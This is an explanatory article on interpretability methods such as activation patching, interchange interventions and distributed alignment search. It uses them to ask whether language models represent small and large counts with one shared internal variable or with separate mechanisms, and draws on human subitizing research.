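# Testing whether a neural network uses one internal variable for small and large numbers by swapping activations across ranges

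## Background: swapping a number inside a neural network

A neural network that counts has to hold the count somewhere inside it before printing an answer. Researchers look for that place by copying part of the network's internal state from one run into another and checking whether the printed number changes to match the run the copy came from. To compare ranges of numbers, they can find the part of the state that controls the answer for small counts, then swap that part between runs with large counts. If the answer still changes to match, the network may hold "3" and "14" in one internal variable. If it doesn't, the network may handle small and large numbers separately, though either result can be misleading.

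Suppose a language model is asked how many items are in the list "plum, fig, pear" and prints 3. Then it is asked the same question about a list of seven tools and prints 7. Some quantity inside the model had a different value in each run, and the printed number depended on it. The aim is to locate that quantity precisely enough to change the model's answer from 3 to 7 without disturbing anything else.

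### Where a count could sit

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called an activation. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applies the methods described below to Alpaca, a fairly small model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each.

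In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. Each token position therefore has a running sum, from which a late layer can read what a much earlier one added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Researchers usually look for a count there, because any information that passes from one layer to a later one at the same position goes through it.

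The count need not stay at one position, though. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) covers six models. In three of them, shifting the count-related part of the activations at the item positions, from the middle layers on, changed the printed answer by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item's worth of shift. Edits at the final position, where the model produces its answer, had little effect. The other three models did not respond to the edits. In the three that did, the count seems to build up across the items and reach the final position only later.

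### Patching, and patching with a prediction

Activation patching needs two inputs. The source input is the one from which an activation comes, and the base input is the one whose run the researcher alters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, lay out the procedure: run the model on the source and save its activations, then run it on the base, overwrite one chosen activation with the saved one, let the remaining layers compute as usual, and see what comes out. (They call the base the "destination".)

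A patch can only reveal what differs between the two inputs. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the base input is "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model stores the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the base sentence shows where it stores the language. The fruit list and the tool list differ in both count and the kind of item listed, so a patch between them transfers both differences.

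Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) patched counts this way in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*. They scattered short records through passages of about 10,000 tokens and asked two models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, how many there were. They then copied the activation at the answer position between prompts with different counts, using only prompts that the model had answered correctly. At the last layer, 95.8% of Qwen's answers and all of Gemma's switched to the source prompt's count, though the samples were small (24 pairs for Qwen and 26 for Gemma). The activation at that layer and position is also almost the printed answer itself. Swapping it may just transfer the word "seven", which would be weak evidence about any count the model used to reach that answer.

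An interchange intervention deals with this by fixing the expected result before the network is patched. The researcher writes a small algorithm with named variables and works out what it would print if one variable took its value from the source. In a slightly harder version of the task, the model must count the list and add a number given in the question. The hypothesised algorithm has two variables, C for the count and K for the number to add, and it prints C + K. The base has three fruits and K = 2, so its answer is 5. The source has seven tools and K = 1, so its answer is 8. Putting the source's C into the base gives 7 + 2 = 9, which neither run printed. If the patched network prints 9, the activation carried the count separately from the final answer. If it prints 8, the patch probably just copied the source's answer.

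A variable such as C, which the algorithm's output depends on, is called a causal variable. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the test in work that includes *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value from the others. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the rest unchanged. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops this into a general theory. Many researchers, including Heimersheim and Nanda, use "activation patching" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, but a test that includes an advance prediction deserves its own name, because without the prediction almost any change in the output can look like a success.

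### Why neurons are the wrong unit

Patching a whole activation moves everything stored at that point, not only the count. Swapping individual neurons (single entries of the activation vector) is more precise, but it works only if the network stores the count in entries that hold nothing else, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

An invented layer with two neurons shows the problem, which is that a single neuron can respond to more than one quantity. The layer stores the number of items in a list and a code for their kind (2 for fruit, 5 for tools), and both neurons respond to both. The count runs along the direction (0.8, 0.6) and the kind along the perpendicular direction (−0.6, 0.8). Three fruits then give the activation 3 × (0.8, 0.6) + 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 3.4), and seven tools give (2.6, 8.2).

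What the swap needs is a subspace: a set of directions in activation space, k of them, whose coordinates a researcher can exchange while leaving everything perpendicular to them as it was. Write the directions as the columns of a matrix R, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. The swap is then

h′ = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base)

Here Rᵀh_base contains the base's k coordinates inside the subspace, and Rᵀh_source contains the source's. Their difference is the change the swap makes, and multiplying it by R converts it to a full-length vector that can be added to the base activation.

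In the two-neuron layer k is 1 and R is the single column (0.8, 0.6). The base coordinate is 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 3.4 = 3. The source coordinate is 0.8 × 2.6 + 0.6 × 8.2 = 7. The difference is 4, so h′ = (1.2, 3.4) + 4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4.4, 5.8). Reading that activation along the two directions gives a count of 7 and a kind of 2, which is to say seven fruits. The other possible swaps do worse:

| Swapped from source into base | New activation | Count | Kind |
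|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1.2, 3.4) | 3 | 2 |
| First neuron | (2.6, 3.4) | 4.12 | 1.16 |
| Second neuron | (1.2, 8.2) | 5.88 | 5.84 |
| Both neurons | (2.6, 8.2) | 7 | 5 |
| Count direction | (4.4, 5.8) | 7 | 2 |

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a search over individual neurons can miss an algorithm that a network implements. Its example is a two-neuron network that computes a logical AND. The network's weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees before adding them up, and an output above zero means "true". With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, giving the base the source's first input should change the answer from false to true. Swapping the first neuron's activation leaves the output at −0.26, which is still false. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees,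 swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives an output of 0.08, which is true.

Trained language models appear to pass information between layers through low-dimensional subspaces of the residual stream. *Talking Heads* traces how two models write features into such subspaces, from which later layers read, and identifies a three-dimensional one in GPT-2. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives some evidence about why swaps work. It argues that a patch can change an answer cleanly only if activations have a systematic structure. To test this, the paper describes simple sentences by which word fills which role (subject, verb, object) and uses that description to predict the difference between source and base activations, the same kind of difference that the swap formula adds. Patching with the predicted difference gave nearly the same results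 as ordinary patching.

### Scoring a swap and learning the directions

One successful swap could be luck, so researchers run many and report interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. It is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the hypothesised algorithm predicts:

IIA = (number of swaps where the network's answer equals the algorithm's) ÷ (number of swaps)

An IIA of 1 means that, on the pairs tested, the subspace behaved exactly as the variable would. What counts as a low score depends on the task. Wu and colleagues asked Alpaca to say yes if a price lay between two bounds and no otherwise. They compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly, so ordinary answers could not distinguish them. Two check the price against one or both bounds, a third works out the midpoint between the bounds, and the fourth stores the whole interval as a single item. Random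 directions gave an IIA of about 0.50 for the boundary checks and 0.60 for the other two, because with only two possible answers many swaps produce the predicted answer by chance. With learned directions, the boundary checks reached or passed 0.85, which was Alpaca's accuracy on the task and so roughly the highest score one could expect. The other two peaked at about 0.72.

Earlier work picked groups of neurons by hand or tried many groups in turn. The 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, or DAS, which learns the directions in R instead. It starts from a random R and draws base and source inputs. The error is the gap between the network's answer after the swap and the answer the swap should produce according to the algorithm. Gradient descent, the method used to train the networks themselves, then adjusts R to reduce this error. The network's weights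 stay frozen, so the search changes only which directions are swapped and cannot teach the network to count. The researcher still chooses the layer, the position, the dimension k and the pairs of inputs, and the choice of pairs matters a lot when the question concerns two ranges of numbers. Wu and colleagues later extended the search to learn k as well.

DAS found structure that the older searches had missed. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether the objects in two pairs are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. The natural algorithm has one variable per pair for whether its objects are equal. For that algorithm, the best IIA from a search through groups of neurons was 0.60, while DAS reached 1.00. The assignment of whole neurons closest to what DAS had learned scored 0.73.

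Their second experiment gives a reason to be cautious about such scores. In a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a subspace that behaved perfectly as the variable "this word implies that word". A further search inside the subspace then split it, with almost no loss, into one part for each word's identity. The model had stored the two words separately, and their relation could be worked out from them later. A subspace that acts as "the count" might likewise hold a record of the separate items, which would also carry their number.

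### Why small and large numbers might differ

The idea that small and large numbers might need different mechanisms comes from the study of people. People who briefly see up to about four dots can say how many there are almost at once and almost without error, which psychologists call subitizing. Beyond four, people who have no time to count can only estimate, and the spread of their estimates grows roughly in proportion to the number, a pattern known as Weber's law. Jevons wrote about the limits of such judgements in 1871, and psychologists still disagree about whether the change near four reflects two separate systems.

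Subitizing may just be estimation at its most precise. If errors scale with the number, they should nearly vanish for two or three. *Does Subitizing Reflect Numerical Estimation?* (Revkin, Piazza and colleagues, 2008) tested this by asking people how many items were in sets of one to eight, and in sets of ten to eighty in steps of ten. The ratios between neighbouring answers are the same in both ranges (2 is to 3 as 20 is to 30), so a system governed by ratios alone should do equally well on each. People were faster and more precise for one to four than for ten to forty. This is strong evidence against plain Weber's law, but not against every single-system theory. *Different reaction times for subitizing, estimation, and texture*, which reports the result, also cites a 2017 model in which one flexible network produces different number ranges.

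The most direct evidence for separate systems for small and large numbers comes from single cells. Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct neuronal representation of small and large numbers*, recorded 801 neurons in 17 people with epilepsy who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe for medical reasons. The patients saw zero to nine dots for half a second and judged whether the number was odd or even. Their errors began to climb at about 3.7 dots and their response times at about 3.6. Of the neurons, 121 responded selectively to number, each firing most for one preferred number and less for others. This tuning was equally narrow for all neurons that preferred 0 to 3, but from about 4 or 5 on it widened steadily as the preferred number increased. Only neurons preferring 0 to 3 fell below their resting rate when other numbers appeared. Clustering the whole population's activity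 separated 0 to 4 from 5 to 9.

Several kinds of break occur in roughly the same place, and it is hard to attribute them all to chance. But the tuning curves also overlapped in order from 0 to 9 without a gap, as expected of a single scale, and Kutter and colleagues leave open whether other brain regions behave alike. Cai, Hofstetter and colleagues (2021), in *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges*, used brain imaging and found that populations tuned to small and large numbers form a continuum in the same maps. Imaging averages over many cells, so it could miss a difference in how sharply individual neurons are tuned.

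The case for one system rests mainly on showing that it can produce the break between exact small numbers and approximate large ones. Cheyette, Wu and Piantadosi (2024), in *Limited Information-Processing Capacity in Vision Explains Number Psychophysics*, build on a derivation that two of them gave in 2020. People meet small sets far more often than large ones; the frequency of a number n falls off roughly as 1/n², so sets of one turn up about 49 times as often as sets of seven. Rarer numbers take more information to specify, so a system that minimizes its errors within a fixed information capacity will represent small numbers exactly and, once that capacity runs out, larger ones less and less precisely. In the 2024 version, the system remembers where objects are, within a limited capacity, and gets the number by adding them up rather than encoding it directly. Consistent with this, people's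 scores on a test of memory for locations predicted how well they estimated quantities.

Other evidence fits both views. When a second task takes up people's attention, their precision for small sets drops to the level usual for large ones. *Groupitizing* counts this among the signs that the two systems are at least closely intertwined. On the one-system view, precision drops because the budget has shrunk. Kutter and colleagues hold that subitizing depends on attention and sharpens an estimate that people make anyway, so without attention only the estimate remains. The question is still open, and *Kicking the mental number line*, from 2026, lists several studies that found no clear boundary in behaviour.

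Artificial networks show similar breaks. Wu, Zhang and Shu (2018), in *Cognitive Deficit of Deep Learning in Numerosity*, trained a network to distinguish images of one to six circles, then tested it on circles whose sizes varied more than in training. It identified four correctly 96% of the time, but five only 67%. In *NumerosityVLM* (2026), the stronger models that take both images and text averaged 95% accuracy for one to four items, 86% for five to twenty and 52% for twenty to a hundred. Shan and colleagues found a similar decline with text. Across the twelve groups of models they tested on short passages, median accuracy without step-by-step reasoning was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and zero for twenty.

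*Counting Circuits* (2026) found that in image-and-text models, activations for one to four dots formed separate clusters while those for larger numbers ran together, as one might expect of a model that subitizes. This finding rests on a t-SNE plot, which projects activations into two dimensions. t-SNE is good at showing clusters but doesn't reliably preserve the distances between them, so a gap on the plot is weak evidence for a second mechanism.

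Falling accuracy on large counts also doesn't show whether a model uses one mechanism or two. At the answer position in Qwen3-8B, Shan and colleagues found that the average activations for neighbouring counts between eight and ten were only about 6% as far apart as those between one and three. A single scale that crowds together toward the top would produce many errors on large counts, but so would a separate, poorer mechanism for large numbers. Swapping the count subspace in both ranges tests whether the model uses the same directions to produce its answer in each, which neither accuracy nor a plot can show.

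## What one shared variable and two separate mechanisms predict

An interchange intervention requires a predicted answer, and "one variable or two mechanisms" is too vague to determine one. The phrase covers at least six arrangements, some of which predict the same answer to the same swap, so it helps to write each one out as a small algorithm.

The examples use the plain counting task, in which the network prints the number of items in a list. Small counts run from 1 to 8 and large counts from 9 to 16. This boundary is invented, and a real network could switch mechanisms at a different count or not at all. If the task also added a number K, as in the earlier example, every predicted answer would rise by the K in the base input.

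Each algorithm has to include the part that uses the number, because a network can encode a number without using it. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) reports that the image generator SD3.5-M follows small number words in a prompt but not large ones. The model's encoding of the prompt still contains information about the large numbers, since a regression on it put large number words in the right order in 89% of pairs, compared with 98% for small ones.

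### Six ways to hold a count

In the simplest arrangement, the algorithm sets one variable, C, to the number of items and prints it. The network represents C along one direction whether C is small or large, and one readout turns it into a printed number.

C could also become less precise as it grows. The algorithm would then set C to the number of items plus an error that typically grows with the count, and print the whole number nearest to C. This roughly follows Weber's law. The network would give many wrong answers for long lists, but it would still use one variable, one direction and one readout.

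The network could also use a rotated copy, keeping one count structure but writing it along different directions in the two ranges. For example, it might write small counts along a direction u and large counts along a perpendicular direction v, with the same spacing between neighbours. Three is then (3, 0) and fourteen is (0, 14). The readout has to cover both directions, most simply by adding the two coordinates. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's number code for text maps onto its code for images after a rotation and a rescaling, and *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) reports correlational evidence of a similar kind across number tasks.

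Two separate mechanisms, in the plainest sense, would mean two variables and a gate. S holds small counts, L holds large ones, and G records which range applies:

- If there are 8 items or fewer, S is the count, L is empty and G is "small".
- If there are more than 8, S is empty, L is the count and G is "large".
- If G is "small", print S. Otherwise print L.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) give a general form for algorithms like this in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They divide the inputs into groups and assign each group its own algorithm. For each input, they set the variables of all the other algorithms to a null value. In their example, the algorithm computes X + Y + Z. It adds X and Y first if X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first if X is between 4 and 6, and adds all three at once if X is above 6. They invented this split to explain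 the definition, but a boundary between small and large counts would have the same form.

Language models seem to contain gates roughly like this. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models short texts in which, for example, a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. They looked for a subspace that selects which colour the model reports, separate from where the model stores each colour. In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping a learned four-dimensional subspace switched the answer to the painting's colour every time. Swapping a random direction did so 58% of the time, which is a high baseline, but the learned subspace clearly exceeds it.

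The two mechanisms could also merge before the network outputs its answer. One route computes a count S for short lists, another computes a count L for long ones, and both write their result along the same output direction. The unused route contributes 0, so the value along that direction is O = S + L, and the network prints O. A transformer needs no extra mechanism for this addition, because every layer adds its result to the residual stream. The two ranges share no computation until the routes merge, and all of it afterward.

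Finally, the network may have no count variable, only many narrow rules. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found this pattern in how language models do arithmetic (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024). One neuron in Llama3-8B fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that interval. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists other rules that respond to remainders, digit patterns or two equal operands. About 200 neurons (some 1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to produce the answers, and Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to a rule. Counting the items in a list may work differently from arithmetic.

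A counting version needs only eight rules. Four of them respond to an interval (1–4, 5–8, 9–12 or 13–16) and four to the remainder after dividing by 4. Each active rule adds one point to every number that fits it, and the network prints the number with the most points. A list of fourteen items activates the rules for 13–16 and for remainder 2, and 14 is the only number that fits both. The remainder rules apply in all four intervals, and the network has no single border between small and large numbers.

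### Reusing the directions and exchanging the value

Let R_small be the subspace a researcher learns on pairs of small counts. The researcher can try it on large counts in two ways, which test different things.

In the subspace reuse test, the base and the source are both large. To put 12 into 14, the researcher computes

h′ = h₁₄ + R_small(R_smallᵀh₁₂ − R_smallᵀh₁₄)

where h₁₂ and h₁₄ are the activations for lists of twelve and fourteen. No activation from a short list enters this calculation. Only the choice of directions comes from the small range, so a success shows that the directions which control small counts also control large ones. Juan and colleagues call this direct reuse. The same design has worked outside arithmetic: Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, found that a direction learned on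 some sentence constructions also worked on constructions left out of its training.

In a cross-range exchange, one input is small and the other is large. Putting 3 into 14 uses the same formula with h₃ in place of h₁₂, so the value itself now crosses the boundary between ranges. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a comparable transfer of information in a subspace from one context to another. An exchange requires more than reuse does, because the two ranges must share a scale and a zero point as well as directions, and the mechanism that processes large counts must also be able to process a 3.

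A subspace that holds only the last digit passes the reuse test but fails the exchange test. For counts from 1 to 8, the last digit and the count are the same, so training on pairs of small numbers can't distinguish them. If the network keeps the tens digit in another subspace, putting 12 into 14 replaces the 4 with a 2 and gives 12, as a shared count variable would. But putting 3 into 14 gives 13 instead of 3, and putting 14 into 3 gives 4 instead of 14. Juan and colleagues found mixed answers of this sort when they split their number subspace in two and filled the parts from different sources, for example one with the answer 52 and one with the answer 67. In 51.6% of cases, the model printed a number with one digit from each source, such as 57 in this example.

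A network with two separate variables can also appear to share one. Suppose the gate reads S unless S is empty. Putting 3 into 14 fills S, so the network prints 3 and the exchange seems to work. Putting 12 into 14 changes nothing, because S is empty in both. Putting 14 into 3 also reveals the separate variables, because it empties S and leaves the network with no count to print. An exchange should therefore run in both directions. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) always reports the score of the worst direction.

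Grant built his method to exchange information between two networks, with a separate learned rotation for each, but the idea also suits two ranges within one network. The researcher reads the source in its own range's subspace and writes the result into the base's:

h′ = h₁₄ + R_large(R_smallᵀh₃ − R_largeᵀh₁₄)

This only makes sense if the columns of R_small and R_large correspond, and finding the correspondence is harder here than it was for Juan and colleagues. They could match the two codes number by number, because an answer such as 52 can come from a text or from an image. That isn't possible here, because no count is both small and large. A researcher could match steps instead, say 3 to 5 with 12 to 14, but that assumes the two ranges have the same spacing, which is part of the question. Alternatively, the researcher could learn the correspondence from exchanges and test it on numbers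 left out of the training, since without that test the learned map could just be a lookup table.

### What each arrangement would print

The table shows each algorithm's predicted answer when the researcher swaps only R_small. The separate routes have two rows because the prediction depends on whether the swap comes before or after the routes merge.

| Arrangement | 3 into 5 | 12 into 14 | 3 into 14 | 14 into 3 |
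|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variable | 3 | 12 | 3 | 14 |
| One variable, falling precision | 3 | 12 or close | 3 | 14 or close |
| Rotated copy | 3 | 14 | 17 | 0 |
| Two variables and a gate | 3 | 14 | 14 | undefined |
| Separate routes, before merging | 3 | 14 | 17 | 0 |
| Separate routes, after merging | 3 | 12 | 3 | 14 |
| Many narrow rules | 3 | 16 | 3 or 15 | 2, 6, 10 or 14 |

Every arrangement predicts 3 when 3 goes into 5. That column only checks that R_small works in the range where the researcher learned it.

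With two variables and a gate, R_small covers S. Lists of twelve and fourteen both leave S empty, so swapping R_small from the list of twelve into the list of fourteen changes nothing, and the answer stays at 14. Swapping it from a list of three into the list of fourteen fills S, but the gate is still set to "large", so the network reads L and prints 14 again. Swapping it from the list of fourteen into the list of three empties S while the gate is set to "small", and the algorithm doesn't define an output for that case. The researcher has to add a rule for it before running the swap, because otherwise any output could be counted as the predicted one. If S stops at 8 on long lists instead of emptying, the prediction for this last swap is 8.

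In practice, R_small might also include the gate G. Two small counts never differ in G, so swapping it between them changes nothing, and training doesn't push it out of the subspace. If R_small includes the gate, putting 3 into 14 would make the network print 3, just as a shared variable would. Putting 12 into 14 would still make it print 14, which a shared variable would not, so there is good reason not to rely on swaps across ranges alone.

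The 17 and the 0 come from adding coordinates. In the rotated copy, putting 3 into 14 leaves the activation at (3, 14), and putting 14 into 3 leaves it at (0, 0). A real network may not add the coordinates so neatly for activations it never normally produces, and a readout that checked the range first would output 14 instead of 17, as the gate does. The results also change if the directions are not quite at right angles. If u and v were 45 degrees apart and the readout for large counts worked along v, putting 12 into 14 would move the answer halfway, to 13.

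The narrow rules lead to the oddest predictions. R_small includes the rules for 1–4 and 5–8 and all four remainder rules, because only these differ between small counts. Putting 12 into 14 therefore changes the remainder from 2 to 0 but leaves the rule for 13–16 active, so only 16 fits both. Putting 3 into 14 changes the remainder to 3 and activates the rule for 1–4, but the rule for 13–16 also stays active, so 3 and 15 tie.

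The reuse column is the most informative because it separates the arrangements in which both ranges use the same directions at the point of the swap from those in which they don't. Some arrangements predict a 14 in that column, but a 14 could also mean that no swap at this layer and position affects large counts. The researcher can check by swapping the large range's native subspace, R_large, which should change the answer from 14 to 12 if swaps there do affect large counts. Keeping the printed answers also helps, because IIA counts 13, 14 and 16 as the same failure even though they point to different arrangements.

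A single swap can't distinguish a variable that stays precise from one that gets less precise as the count grows. If precision falls, the errors over many swaps should cluster around the source's count and spread out as that count grows. Swaps with R_large should produce much the same errors as swaps with R_small, because the imprecision is in the count itself, not in the choice of directions.

One variable and separate routes that have already merged predict the same result in every column, so more swaps at the same place can't distinguish them. Swaps at an earlier layer might. A control task can also give some evidence. Boguraev and colleagues included sentences that call for the same next words as their test sentences but lack the grammatical structure they were studying, and their learned directions transferred much less to these sentences. A comparable control for counting would ask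 the model to repeat a number it has just read. If R_small controls that answer too, it may hold only the number that the model is about to print. It could equally be a general number code that counting also uses, since Juan and colleagues found the same geometry for numbers that a model repeated as for numbers it had worked out.

### One variable at which layer, and under which maps?

The claim that the network has one count variable is testable only if it specifies the layer, the position, the subspace to swap, the expected effect and the range of counts. For example, a testable version is that at layer 20 and the final position, swapping one particular two-dimensional subspace changes the printed count as swapping C would, for every count from 1 to 16. Changing any of these choices can change the result.

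The choice of layer to swap matters because a network computes in stages. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10, then searched each layer for the individual numbers, the partial sums and the total. They could swap each number separately up to layer 4, but by layer 11 they could swap only the total. In the layers between, no algorithm with any intermediate steps fitted perfectly.

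The same experiment shows why the claim should state the size of the subspace. A 256-dimensional subspace spread over all token positions passed the test for the total at every layer, including layers where the network had not yet added anything. This is because a subspace that can hold all three numbers also determines their sum. Likewise, swapping a subspace large enough to hold S, L and the gate would produce the source's count in every column of the table.

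Within a single model, changing the position of the swap can reverse the result. Steele and colleagues report from a companion study that a subspace learned on what a character believes also worked for what is true in reality, at 89–95% of its usual strength, when they swapped it at the word that states the value. When they swapped it at the word where the question picks out belief or reality, transfer fell below 0.30 on a scale where 1 is full transfer. A count might behave the same way, with a shared store and separate mechanisms for looking it up. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that small transformers kept no running count at any position and recomputed it from the input tokens at every step, so a swap at one step could fail in both ranges.

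Anyone claiming that the network uses one shared variable also has to say which output that variable controls. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that sends blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. They found a subspace that controlled which colour the model reported. Swapping activations in it changed the reported colour every time but never changed who received the object. A subspace that controls the answer to "how many?" might similarly have no effect on whether the model says there are more than ten.

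The class of maps is the most fundamental of these conditions. In the network with two variables and a gate, a researcher could define C as "S if the gate is set to small, otherwise L", which always equals the count. A map that could compute this if-then step would extract C, swap it and write it back, so two mechanisms would look like one variable. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can be aligned with any network that solves the task if the map is unrestricted. With flexible non-linear maps, they also reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights, which couldn't solve the task.

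DAS avoids this by allowing only rotations, so each variable must have its own directions, at right angles to those of the others. Even allowing any invertible linear map makes the result harder to interpret. In one version of the task that Grant and colleagues gave to recurrent networks, rotations did not find a clean count, while these more general maps found one with an IIA above 95%. The general maps did equally well for a program with one counter that goes up and then down, and for a program with two counters that only go up. The single counter is the difference between the other two, so a linear map can compute it from them, which may be why both programs fit.

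## Choosing the number pairs and the place to intervene

The predictions above assume that the source and the base differ in their count and little else, and that the researcher swaps activations where the network is using the count. If either assumption fails, one variable can look like two. This can happen because a longer list also has more commas and tokens and often has a two-digit answer, or because the network may form large counts in later layers than it forms small ones.

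### Matching the two ranges

The model needs to count correctly in both ranges, because otherwise a failed swap between large counts may only reflect its trouble with long lists. Suitable models are easy to find. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 models counted lists of up to 20 items with 78% accuracy at two billion parameters, 96% at four billion and 100% at nine billion. But accuracy also depends on how the list is formatted. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, one model could count 89 copies of a letter separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, found that two small models miscounted ten identical words separated by spaces but counted them correctly when commas separated them. The researcher should therefore check accuracy on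 the same prompts that will be used for the swaps.

The researcher should also set the ranges before running any swaps. Scores vary from count to count partly by chance, so anyone who tries every boundary and reports the one with the largest drop in score will find an apparent break in almost any network.

The gaps between source and base should be the same size in both ranges. Suppose a swap moves the count 80% of the way to the source's value, and the model prints the nearest whole number. A gap of 2 becomes a shift of 1.6, which rounds to 2, so the model prints the predicted answer. It also does so with a gap of 1, but not with a gap of 3 or more. If the ranges were 1–4 and 5–16 and all pairs of different numbers were equally common, the same swap would have an IIA of 83% in the small range and 32% in the large one.

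Ranges of equal width avoid this. With 1–8 and 9–16, adding 8 to both numbers turns every small pair into a large one, so swapping 3 into 5 becomes swapping 11 into 13. The ratios still differ, and no set of pairs can match both gaps and ratios across the two ranges.

Each count should appear equally often in the training pairs. If most pairs involve 1, 2 or 3, the learned subspace may fit those counts and do badly on 7 and 8, even though these are also in the small range. It is easy to oversample small counts in networks that count step by step, such as the recurrent networks discussed later, because every run that reaches twenty passes through three. Discarding prompts that the model got wrong also skews the sample, since it usually removes more long lists than short ones, so the researcher should balance the pairs afterwards. *Getting to the Point* (2026), a study of counting in images,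 uses 5,184 pairs, with 576 for each count from 1 to 9.

### Separating the count from length and digits

In a plain list, several other quantities grow with the count. A list of 14 items has 13 commas, and if every item and comma is one token, the last item comes 22 tokens later than in a list of three. A subspace that tracks commas or positions could therefore be mistaken for one that tracks the count.

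One solution is to mix fruits and tools in each list, ask only about the fruits, and vary the total length independently of the answer. The source and base in each pair should have the same total length so that their positions line up. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* used such mixed lists and found that the count and the length lay along nearly perpendicular directions. But the six models counted correctly on only 10–48% of these lists, even with counts they handled easily in plain lists.

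Another option is to keep plain lists and add neutral text before the shorter ones, so that the last item always falls at the same position. When the same study copied activations from one list to another, padding that brought the positions closer together restored exact answers in 7 of 11 cases. In two models, however, the longest list they could count was only 0.52 to 0.78 times its usual length when an easy extra task came before it. Both controls have drawbacks, so the researcher needs to measure accuracy again after adding either one.

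Both ranges should use the same items, because *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) found that accuracy depends on what the model is counting. Single-token items also help, mainly by keeping positions aligned, since more tokens don't necessarily make counting harder. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), every model counted random strings more accurately than common words, although the strings took about four times as many tokens.

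The answers should also have the same number of tokens in both ranges. Some models use one token per digit, so every answer from 10 to 19 starts with the same token, "1". *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* found that in such models, a swap at the last layer controls only the first digit. Moving last-layer activations from a prompt whose answer is 12 into one whose answer is 14 would therefore still give 14, which is also the result we would expect if the model used separate mechanisms for the two ranges.

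Llama 3 avoids this problem by having a single token for every number up to 999, but its activations still seem to encode digits. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes (simple readouts fitted to activations) to recover the digits of numbers up to 2,000. Each probe maps a digit to a point on a circle, with consecutive digits 36 degrees apart, so 9 is next to 0. In Llama 3 8B, the probes recovered all the digits of a new number 91% of the time, averaged over layers. A probe that read the whole number from a single circle succeeded less than 1% of the time.

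To test whether the model uses these digits, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, for example. The model printed exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases and came close in about half. A comparable edit along a straight number line succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digits affect the output, but the low rate of exact answers suggests that other information does too.

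If counts use the same code, a subspace learned on 1–8 could fail at 10 because the tens digit changes there for the first time, rather than because the number is larger. However, Levy and Geva studied numbers that a model reads, not totals that it works out, and the evidence from counting is weaker. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* decoded the last digit of a count from later layers, but rotating the matching circle at the last layer changed at most 6 of 180 answers in any model, and never to the predicted number.

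The boundary between 8 and 9 in the examples would be a poor choice for a real test because seven of the eight large counts have two digits and none of the small ones do. Ranges of 1–4 and 5–8 avoid this problem and put the boundary where people's performance changes. A researcher interested in larger counts can add 11–14 and 15–18. If a subspace learned on 11–14 works on 15–18, but one learned on 5–8 fails on 11–14, the extra digit is a likely cause of the failure.

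### Where a list holds its count

The most detailed evidence about where to swap activations comes from *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2025). They studied two text models, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and two models that also take images, InternVL3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, all with roughly seven or eight billion parameters. The text prompts listed one to nine fruits, either all the same or mixed, with the question before or after the list. The images showed one to nine simple shapes.

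The CountScope tool uses the model itself to read a count out of an activation. It consists of a short prompt with a placeholder item and a counting question. The researcher copies an activation from another list into the placeholder, and the model's answer shows which count the activation contained. Copying from successive items in a list that repeated one fruit gave 1, 2, 3 and so on. The probability of the right number was 1.00 for each of the first five items and 0.84 for the ninth. Each item therefore seems to hold a running count.

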